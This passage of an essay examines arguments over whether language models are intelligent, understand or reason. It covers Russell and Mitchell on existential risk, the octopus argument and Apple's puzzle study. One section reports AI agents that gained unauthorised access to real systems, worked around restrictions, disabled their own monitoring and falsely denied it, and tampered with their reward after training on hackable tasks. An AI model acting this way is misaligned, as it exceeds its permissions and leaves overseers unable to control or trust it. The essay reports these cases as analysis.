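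This sets a standard that nothing physical could meet. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of nerve cells, people would fail it too, but nobody would conclude that they had never been intelligent. It also confuses how engineers trained a system with what the system learned to do. Natural selection explains why we have brains without explaining how anybody does long division. Bergen made much the same point about LLMs to Johnson: "we do not understand why we were successful".

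### The exchange without the word

Most of this exchange is about the word "intelligent". A smaller but more important part is about how LLMs work and what they will fail at. Consciousness comes up less than one might expect, although one critic's position may depend on something just as hard to restate.

We can see this by giving the word subscripts. Let intelligence-1 be the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Let intelligence-2 be that ability when it comes from processes that resemble human thought in the ways that matter. Let intelligence-3 be a real grasp of what one's symbols mean, which Feser and Searle think a computer can never have. The four say that LLMs have intelligence-1. Maudlin denies that they have intelligence-2, and Feser denies that they have intelligence-3. All three claims can be true at once. Pothos and Widdows (2026), in *Natural, Artificial,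 and Human Intelligences*, come close to making this distinction when they ask whether chatbots are intelligent in the way that we are "or otherwise". *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post published four days after the Comment, says that human-level intelligence is a tangle of different abilities, so the answer to the question in the title is yes in one sense and no in another.

Several of the objections turn out to be about the word "intelligence" rather than about what AI systems do. Story and the four agree that chatbots have no limbs to act with. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form its own goals, and he and the four agree that LLMs didn't do this. They still disagree about whether a system that doesn't form its own goals can be called generally intelligent.

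But people had reasons for wanting AI to be called intelligent or not. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, says that AGI, as the Comment uses it, is only "a category choice", and spends most of the article arguing that it is a bad one, because people who hear that a machine is intelligent will trust it to judge and advise when they shouldn't. Salvaggio would rather say that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also fear misplaced trust. On the other side, the four compare their conclusion to those of Copernicus and Darwin, and want people to rethink their place in the world. This is metalinguistic negotiation, and it isn't merely verbal, because trust and authority may depend on the outcome. But the parties would do better to argue about trust directly. Whether a patient should rely on a chatbot's diagnosis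 depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and whether anyone will notice its mistakes, and we can find out both without deciding whether it is intelligent.

The factual part of the disagreement begins where critics say what LLMs can't do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give firm answers even when the material included warnings about the uncertainty. A disagreement about process should involve differences like this, where two processes behave alike on easy cases but differently on hard ones. Elisa Freschi's objection at Daily Nous also implies a difference in behaviour. If babies pick up patterns from a few examples and LLMs need a great many,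 then LLMs should do badly wherever there is little to learn from.

Whatever one calls these systems, new evidence counts against two of these claims. One commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, argued that LLMs can fill gaps between things they have seen but can't go beyond them, and saw no reason to expect that they would ever produce original proofs. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported that month in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long tasks. In November the evaluator METR reported, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ...",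 that public models complete half of some sets of largely software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

The proof probably should change the commenter's verdict, because the commenter chose original proofs as the example of what LLMs would never do. It is harder to tell whether it should change the verdict of Quattrociocchi and colleagues. They dismissed earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems as rapid searching and recombining of known techniques, so a correct proof is not enough for them. They want to know how the model found it. That is a fair demand if they can say what a better process would look like and what it would let a model do that recombination wouldn't. Without such an account, any proof could count as recombination, since human mathematicians use known techniques too.

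The replacement words can cause the same trouble as the original one. Another commenter at Leiter Reports pointed out that "going beyond the training data" is hard to define. An LLM's training data includes a good part of the internet, but texts can differ in so many ways that almost any new question goes beyond the data in some respect. "Processes like ours" is no clearer, because a machine could resemble us at one level of description and not at another. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* borrows three such levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem that a system solves, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. Nobody can check whether a machine is "appropriately similar" to us, in Maudlin's phrase, until a level is specified, and evidence about what happens inside language models bears mostly on the second.

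The complaint that intelligence isn't one thing also raises the factual question of whether success at some tasks is good evidence of ability at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, in patterns we don't see in people. If they are right, a gold medal in mathematics is much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a teenager's. The Comment's case depends on such inferences, because it treats success on a sample of hard tasks as evidence of ability at almost all of them.

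That leaves consciousness and meaning. The Comment's definition doesn't mention experience, and most of the published critics argue about performance and process. Salvaggio, however, suspects that when people hear "AGI" they imagine a machine that is aware of what it knows. That is a good reason to say plainly whether one is claiming that AI has such awareness, but it doesn't show that the Comment was claiming it.

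Feser is the hardest critic to place. He rejects the idea of inferring the best explanation. He says nobody treats it as a hypothesis that stage magicians only simulate magic, because we know they use ordinary tricks. In the same way, he says, we know that computers respond to the physical shapes of symbols and not to their meanings, and better programs would only make the simulation more convincing. So no performance would change his verdict, and his dispute with the four isn't about what LLMs will do. He may have reached bedrock if grasping a meaning can't be explained in more basic terms. Otherwise, he and the four are using "intelligence" for different things.

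The comparison with magic doesn't settle which. Real magic would have to break the laws of nature, which a trick can't do. It is much less clear what a real intellect would have to do that a perfect simulation couldn't. Feser's post doesn't name any specific behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never manage, though a commenter under the post asked for one.

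## Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on whether an intelligent machine could be dangerous

The dispute over the *Nature* Comment was about which systems to call intelligent. Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell argued about whether a machine more intelligent than people might wipe out humanity. One listener concluded that they, too, were only using a word in different senses.

Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated in February 2021 on a podcast from the Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series. The motion called "the quest for true AI" one of the great existential risks of our time, meaning a risk to humanity's survival. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the author of *Human Compatible*, argued for the motion, and Mitchell, who works on complexity at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it (Munk Debates, *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*).

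Russell compared AI developers to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then lost his food and his family to the wish. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body on whose council Mitchell sat, Russell said companies make the same mistake when they build a system to maximise clicks on a web page. A machine with one fixed objective gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out. Russell had earlier given a more alarming example, in which a superintelligent system has to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to get rid of all the people.

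Mitchell replied that superintelligence was a long way off. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, she also objected to the example itself. She said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean even when our instructions are incomplete. She argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman.

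### Were they arguing about a word?

The post's author thought that Russell and Mitchell had no real disagreement about powerful machines. By "intelligent", Russell meant able to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly or helpful. English allows both uses. We might hesitate to call a company intelligent if it is very good at pursuing one short-sighted goal, and we might call a horse intelligent because it responds so well to us, though it hardly influences the future. In the second sense, a machine that turned everything into paperclips wouldn't be intelligent, and the author called this a purely terminological point.

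The author then dropped the word, as the method of elimination requires, and wished that Russell and Mitchell had instead debated whether a system with the power to shape the future, but without the helpfulness, would threaten humanity. But the author didn't check whether they would have disagreed about that.

Russell says a system could be very capable, in the sense of achieving many kinds of goals in unfamiliar situations, and still not act on what people intend. If Mitchell used "intelligent" just to mean "helpful", she could agree with him and add that she would call such a system something else.

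Mitchell's published work suggests that she wouldn't agree. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), a newspaper article replying to Russell, she wrote that common sense, values and social judgement would restrain a machine in pursuing its objectives, and that general intelligence "cannot exist" without them. She went on to say that she believed general intelligence couldn't be separated from emotions and supposedly irrational biases, but that she couldn't prove it. A definition wouldn't need proof, so she was making a prediction. She predicted that engineers won't be able to build a machine with the breadth and flexibility of human thought without also giving it something like human values, whereas Russell expects that they will.

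A later debate supports the same conclusion. In June 2023, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Mitchell opposed a motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The motion didn't mention "true" AI, so she couldn't have defeated it by saying what true AI is.

Mitchell couldn't really have defeated the 2021 motion that way either, because it was about the *quest* for true AI. Even if true AI is kind by definition, people trying to build it might first build something powerful and unkind.

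They also disagreed about timing. In 2019 Mitchell thought that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". That forecast looks much less plausible after what AI systems did in mathematics and programming in 2026.

### The orthogonality thesis

Mitchell's main target in print was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", a final goal being something an agent pursues for its own sake. Orthogonal lines are at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. For example, a brilliant agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

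Bostrom explicitly defined intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than that. Derek Parfit, for example, thought a man would be irrational if he cared about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom didn't need to disagree, because such a man could still be superb at planning, for instance when scheduling all his dental appointments for Tuesdays. Similarly, Bostrom allowed that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but a machine might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever it takes to understand them.

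He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also said in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal.

If "intelligence" is defined as skill at finding means to ends, the thesis is hard to deny, partly because such skill can serve any end. But we can't infer from it which goals a machine is likely to have after the kind of training that companies actually use. Similarly, it is logically possible to become a great chef without ever enjoying food, but we would expect few great chefs to be like that.

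Mitchell made her fullest case against the thesis in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She drew on research into embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body, perception and emotion as well as abstract reasoning. The parts of the brain that control thought are richly connected to those that control the senses and movement, and many of our abstract concepts seem to rest on physical ones, as when we talk about grasping an idea. She concluded that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that it isn't at all clear these can be separated. She thought Bostrom and Russell were imagining a machine that combined superhuman intelligence with a computer's speed and precision but somehow lacked basic common sense.

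Bostrom's paper contains a reply to this evidence, all of which comes from humans. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to us to have had very different minds, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. Traits that always occur together in human brains may occur separately in a machine with a different design.

A worse problem for Mitchell is that people have the full set of emotions, values and common sense, and still don't reliably do what other people want. A con man, for example, has to understand very well what his victims hope for. If a machine did acquire "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy" along with its intelligence, that would surely be a reason to worry more about it.

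Mitchell made a stronger point in 2019 when she wrote that an intelligent machine would develop its objectives through being embedded in human society and culture, rather than having someone simply insert them. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so her account fits them better than one in which an engineer types in a single goal.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

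The claim that an intelligent machine would grasp what we mean is easily confused with the claim that it would do what we mean. Russell's climate machine might not realise that people want to be alive to enjoy the restored climate. Mitchell is right that it would then be missing something a child knows, and it is hard to see such a machine outwitting everybody. But it might also realise this perfectly well and go ahead anyway, because its objective covers only carbon dioxide. It need not be stupid to do that. The god in Ovid's version of the Midas story likewise grants the wish even though he can see that it is a bad one.

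A reader made this distinction in a comment under the Alignment Forum post. The reader thought a capable AI would have a good chance of telling what we say from what we mean, but wouldn't necessarily correct its own goals to match what we mean. People sometimes find out exactly what their parents wanted them to want and still keep their own desires. So Mitchell could be right that a machine would understand what we mean, and Russell could still be right about how it would act.

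The distinction also matters to engineers. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) studied simulations in which AI agents helped users do harm. They asked whether an agent had failed to recognise the harm or had recognised it and carried on, and they point out that the two failures need different safeguards.

In 2021 Russell and Mitchell had to argue mostly from thought experiments. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, were publishing reports about agents that had done things nobody wanted. The cases below come from tests and from the companies' internal work, not from customers' use. In the cybersecurity tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards.

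Some of the failures look like misunderstandings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic gave a preliminary analysis of three of these cases and a separate one in Britain. It suggested that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, which it called motivated reasoning. The setup might have fooled a person too, and Anthropic partly blamed it, because the testers had given Claude false information and one fictional target shared its name with a real website.

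But the same analysis identified a second failure, recklessness, because the models were willing to do harm on the real internet to solve a test. Anthropic hadn't yet settled whether the models had knowingly ignored the signs. In the British case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

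Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases that raise the same question. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged that the effects were minimal. Still, a restriction is a fairly clear sign of what somebody wants, and an agent that works around one has usually noticed it.

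In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its AI agents had weakened the systems monitoring them during internal coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One had been told earlier not to send messages during a search, and took this as a reason to silence alerts to the security team. The other falsely told the user that it hadn't removed its monitor.

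These agents considered what people wanted and reached a convenient answer. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) notes that OpenAI hadn't determined whether they were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. Overzealous agents would have failed to work out what people meant, while evasive ones would have failed to act on it. The false denial fits evasion better, although an agent that had lost track of its own changes might have said the same thing. Motivated reasoning makes the two failures harder to separate, because a system's goals can affect what it concludes people meant.

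The reports don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as its four, but many of those transcripts would have given the model no opportunity to do anything similar. Nine runs out of 43 is a high rate, but that kind of test encourages persistence and looking for ways round obstacles.

An experiment gives better evidence on whether good conduct comes with capability. Anthropic further trained one of its models on 80 sets of tasks that were open to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before the extra training and on several of its public models, and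 none behaved as badly.

So further training made a capable model's conduct much worse. This is close to what Russell feared, since the model learned to pursue the score rather than what its designers wanted the score to measure. Anthropic also found that other training can substantially reduce reward hacking. Capability seems to guarantee neither good nor bad conduct, at least in models like these.

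Mitchell could answer that none of these systems has general intelligence, and that her claim was about machines that do. This reply would be fair if she could say which abilities such a machine must have without mentioning how it behaves. Otherwise she could dismiss any machine that misbehaved as not yet intelligent, and no evidence could count against her claim.

### What a kinder definition can't do

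If we call a machine intelligent only when it has good values and sound judgement, then an intelligent machine would never wipe us out. But a company about to release a new system learns nothing from this. To find out whether the system is intelligent in this sense, the company would first have to find out whether it might do something terrible. Similarly, if we used "medicine" only for substances that do more good than harm, it would be true that medicines are good for you, but we would still have to find out whether a particular substance does more good than harm.

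Another commenter under the Alignment Forum post called "intelligence" an "applause light", a word that people associate with everything good. People who use it that way and refuse to call a ruthless machine intelligent may be encouraging developers to aim for something better, which would be sensible conceptual engineering. They would then need another word for machines that are merely very capable, because those are the ones Russell is worried about.

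Mitchell might be worried about some of them too. In the debate she said that people should pay attention to surveillance, to racial and gender bias, and to companies deploying untrustworthy AI systems. A very capable system that doesn't do what people intend is untrustworthy, whether or not it is truly intelligent. She and Russell would still disagree about how much damage it could do, and how soon.

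## Do language models understand and reason?

Russell and Mitchell were arguing about a machine that nobody had built. People disagree just as sharply about whether the language models they already use understand what they read and can reason about it. Experiments have settled some points in this dispute.

### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They made their case with a story in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it becomes good at predicting what each person will say next. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of them.

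For a while this works. The octopus can manage small talk, and when the woman at the other end describes her new coconut catapult, it can reply that the catapult is a great idea. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help. Bender and Koller said that it had learned only the form of the language, or which marks tend to follow which. They defined meaning as the relation between those marks and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually something outside language.

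Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail in an emergency. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model of the time, and got nonsense back. Today's models answer such questions sensibly. But Bender and Koller also claim that even when the woman accepts the octopus's reply, its meaning comes from her, and no answer could refute that.

A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this view its slogan when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together according to how probable the combinations are, without reference to meaning. People remember the paper for that phrase, though much of it was about other matters, such as the energy large models use and the prejudices in internet text.

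*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer 2022) describes a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language processing. Of the 480 people who answered, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 per cent disagreed.

This disagreement about language models may be less deep than it looks, because the question left everyone to decide for themselves what counts as "non-trivial". Two researchers who expected exactly the same behaviour from such a model could have given opposite answers.

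According to Mitchell and Krakauer, those who credit the models with understanding point mainly to their performance. Those who deny it say that the models have no experience or mental model of the world, and that fluent text fools us, as it fooled users of Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. Another scholar thought "understanding" was the wrong category because a language model is more like a library than an agent. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves suggested that statistical models this large might have a new, nonhuman kind of understanding, suited to different problems from ours. They thought the debate mattered because it affects how far we can trust machines to drive cars or diagnose diseases.

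### Four things "understanding" can mean

These arguments are about at least four different things, which the subscript gambit can separate:

- **Understanding-1** is using language reliably, including in unfamiliar cases.
- **Understanding-2** is having an internal model of the world and using it to produce answers.
- **Understanding-3** is using words that are connected to things outside text.
- **Understanding-4** is experiencing what the words describe.

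Experiments can settle whether a system uses language reliably, though a careless experiment can give the wrong answer. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads a short argument, such as that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The model then chooses whether "grand theft auto is a felony" or "grand theft auto is not a felony" fits the argument. BERT, an early model, did almost as well as people. Then researchers noticed that words like "not" helped give away the right answer. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT did no better than guessing. So those who denied that BERT understood the arguments were right, and anyone could check their evidence.

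Good answers alone can't show that a system has an internal model of the world, but researchers can also examine and alter its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas between the activity for Dallas and the answer. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was using an intermediate fact that appeared nowhere in the question, rather than just a learned association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin".

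That is good evidence of a small piece of an internal model. It doesn't show how much of the world the language model represents, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review a wider range of such work and report that some artificial neurons respond to specific concepts and that models contain circuits that support multi-step reasoning.

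The same review describes a case in which a model lacked some everyday knowledge. Psychologists test whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs by asking, for example, what someone will expect to find in a bag labelled "chocolate" that really contains popcorn. Tomer Ullman changed the test by making the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often failed this one, and Ullman doubted that such models keep track of beliefs at all. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these mistakes disappeared when they spelled out what followed from details like the transparent bag. The models had been missing a fact about bags, which is a different failure from being unable to represent what somebody believes. Asking whether a system has a model of the world is therefore too crude, because it may have one that covers state capitals but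 not bags.

The link between words and things is harder to test. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, imagines two communities whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. By coincidence, their languages contain the same words in the same patterns. A model trained on one community's text would be identical to a model trained on the other's, so nothing in it could determine which world its words were about. Nissani concludes that language models don't understand anything they write. The argument requires only that the coincidence be possible, even though it is extremely unlikely.

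This shows that patterns in text don't by themselves fix what the words refer to. A real model's words may still refer to something, because its training text came from one community and not the other. Most of us have only read about Antarctica, but we can talk about it because other people have been there. Nissani could answer that we at least learned other concepts directly from the world. No test of the model's replies could settle this, since they would be the same in both worlds. A camera would change the model's situation, and many leading models now process images and sound, but Searle argued, in his answer about the robot in the Chinese room, that a camera only supplies more symbols.

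The remaining issue is experience. Mitchell and Krakauer report one argument that a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. There is no agreed experiment to test this, and the dispute is really about consciousness. Sceptics who mean only that language models have never felt a tickle should say so, because most people on the other side would agree.

### Apple's four puzzles

The word "reason" has caused a similar argument. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The researchers tested the models on four puzzles that could be made harder by adding pieces while keeping the rules the same. They avoided the usual mathematics tests because models might have seen the answers in training.

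| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*n* − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, never moving backwards | (*n* + 1)^2 − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
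| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | Mostly at 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks from two stacks into one, in a set order | Roughly proportional to *n* | By about 30 blocks |

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each tried every size of puzzle 25 times. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move counted as failure. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but as the difficulty rose further, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both.

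Two results were more surprising than the collapse. The models wrote more working as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. And when the researchers put a complete method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same number of disks.

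Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took this as confirmation. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that even the newest reasoning models couldn't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data.

### Was the test fair?

Some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution because they had six or more pairs and a boat that held only three people. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and Apple dropped those puzzles from the revised version. The correction didn't explain why the models already struggled with three pairs.

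Lawsen, who credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, also blamed limits on the length of answers. This objection is weaker. The limits are set in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each Hanoi move takes about ten. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for 12 disks, but the models were failing at eight, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen corrected an earlier calculation and argued instead that the models stop before they have to, citing one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early doesn't explain illegal moves, such as putting a large disk on a small one, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves.

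In Lawsen's other test, several models had to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Apple's researchers replied that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, and compared the models to a student who wants to use software in an exam on doing integration by hand. They also cited the Chinese room to show that someone can use tools without understanding. They were now arguing about what deserves to be called reasoning, rather than where models fail.

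Later experiments support parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the full solution was no longer a problem. The model still had difficulty at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving the same disks back and forth indefinitely. But on River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, the model could transport 100 pairs in a boat for four. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three were much harder for it because so few sequences of moves work.

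Newer models can solve larger puzzles before they fail, but their accuracy still collapses on long puzzles when they have to write out every step unaided. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of the problems it tried and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 per cent, but both eventually failed as the puzzles grew, and hardly any model could solve even the easiest Sudoku.

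### Slips, or a failure to reason?

Utsho and colleagues, unlike most people in this debate, say what they mean by reasoning. They mean producing a sequence of steps that leads from the starting position to the goal, with each step obeying the rules and fitting with the steps before it. The models they tested failed abruptly as the puzzles grew. The researchers had predicted this for a model that relies on matching patterns, and a gradual decline for one that really follows a procedure.

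But a system that follows the right procedure and occasionally slips would also fail abruptly, as might an inattentive person copying out the solution, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 per cent of Apple's eight-disk puzzles. If it had a 1 in 150 chance of a mistake on each move, whatever the size of the puzzle, it would have scored about 81 per cent with five disks, 43 per cent with seven, 18 per cent with eight and 3 per cent with nine.

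Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed this idea into a theory and tested it. A model's attention mechanism works out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. They suppose that it is always slightly off, that these errors build up over a long task, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. If *c* is the length of the task, the accuracy *a* is

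a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here *r* measures how noisy the model is, *q* is roughly the number of ways in which it could plausibly go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With *r* at 0.0001, accuracy falls from 98 per cent on a task of length 50 to 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200, so a steady build-up of small errors looks like a sudden collapse.

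They tried three models on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. In their Hanoi test, they gave the models a simple rule for finding each move and labelled the disks in a random order, so that remembering a published solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed in the way Apple had described, and the formula fitted the results well. But the formula has two adjustable numbers and could fit many gradual declines, so the fit alone isn't strong evidence. More impressively, the theory suggested a remedy. Labelling each digit in a multiplication with its place should make it easier for a model to attend to the right one, and a small Gemini model that did this was more accurate than a larger Gemini model that didn't.

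*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a separate call to a language model for each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, repeated each call, and chose among the answers by vote. The system solved a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The paper does not try to settle whether the language model was "really" reasoning.

Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning. It is one by Utsho and colleagues' definition, because the steps stop obeying the rules. This part of the disagreement is verbal, since one side uses "reasoning" to mean knowing what to do next, while the other also requires doing it correctly hundreds of times in a row. Both abilities matter, and an employer might care more about the second.

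### What results in mathematics refute

Apple's paper suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Results in mathematics soon put that in doubt.

Later in 2025, as Keller and Eisenmann note, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problems are new each year, so a model can't simply recall the answers.

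OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 is harder to explain if language models only parrot their training data. The conjecture had been open for 80 years, so there was no published disproof for the model to repeat.

Some systems also write proofs that a computer can check. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on Olympiad problems in 2024, writes its proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. Lean rejects the whole proof if a single step breaks the rules, as Apple's simulator did with puzzle solutions. So by Utsho and colleagues' definition, a system reasons if its proofs pass Lean.

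These results refute the claims that systems built on language models can only reproduce solutions they have seen, and that a "barrier" keeps them from solving hard new problems. Anyone who meant either of these things by saying that such systems don't reason should now change their mind.

Apple's narrower finding still stands, because Apple deliberately didn't allow tools, whereas a model that works with a proof checker can find its mistakes and try again. A system can prove a great theorem and still lose its place in a long list of disk moves, just as a mathematician can.

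The octopus argument is harder to assess. Its prediction about emergencies has held up poorly, but Bender and Koller's main claim was about systems that learn from text alone. Developers now also train models on images, on people's ratings of their answers and on rewards for solving problems, so a proof by such a model doesn't show what a system can learn from text alone. It also doesn't show that the model's words refer to anything, in the sense that concerns Nissani, or that finding the proof feels like anything to the model. Claims that models lack reference or feeling were never about performance, so even proofs of the remaining great conjectures wouldn't refute them.

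### The question about mechanism

A sceptic may object that discussing definitions misses the point. People who ask whether a model "really" reasons often want to know how it gets its answers, which is a question about the machine rather than the word "reason".

This objection is right. Suppose two children both get full marks for adding two-digit numbers, but one has learned to carry and the other has memorised a lot of sums. Whether or not we say the second child "can add", the children differ in a way that will show when the numbers have three digits. BERT was like the second child. If its critics had accepted that the dispute was only about the word "understand", nobody would have looked for the clue that gave away the answers.

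Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next word doesn't tell us how it works, as Keller and Eisenmann also argue. But the model may not have learned a sensible method, and the evidence so far is mixed. When Raju and Netrapalli gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ordinary addition problems, its errors followed no regular pattern as the numbers got longer. They suspected it was using different methods for different lengths, and once they made it follow a single method, its errors fitted their formula.

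Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the answer, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. The model hadn't memorised the sum, but it hadn't used the method children learn at school either. Yet when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its answer described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Whether to call the actual process reasoning is a matter of taste, but whether it still works for 20-digit numbers is a factual question.

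## Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis on whether intelligence can be general

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about whether any intelligence is general, including human intelligence. This is a much broader question about generality than whether a model's way of adding still works on longer numbers. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was leaving Meta to start his own company. Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, runs Google DeepMind.

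The argument began on 15 December with a podcast episode, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves.

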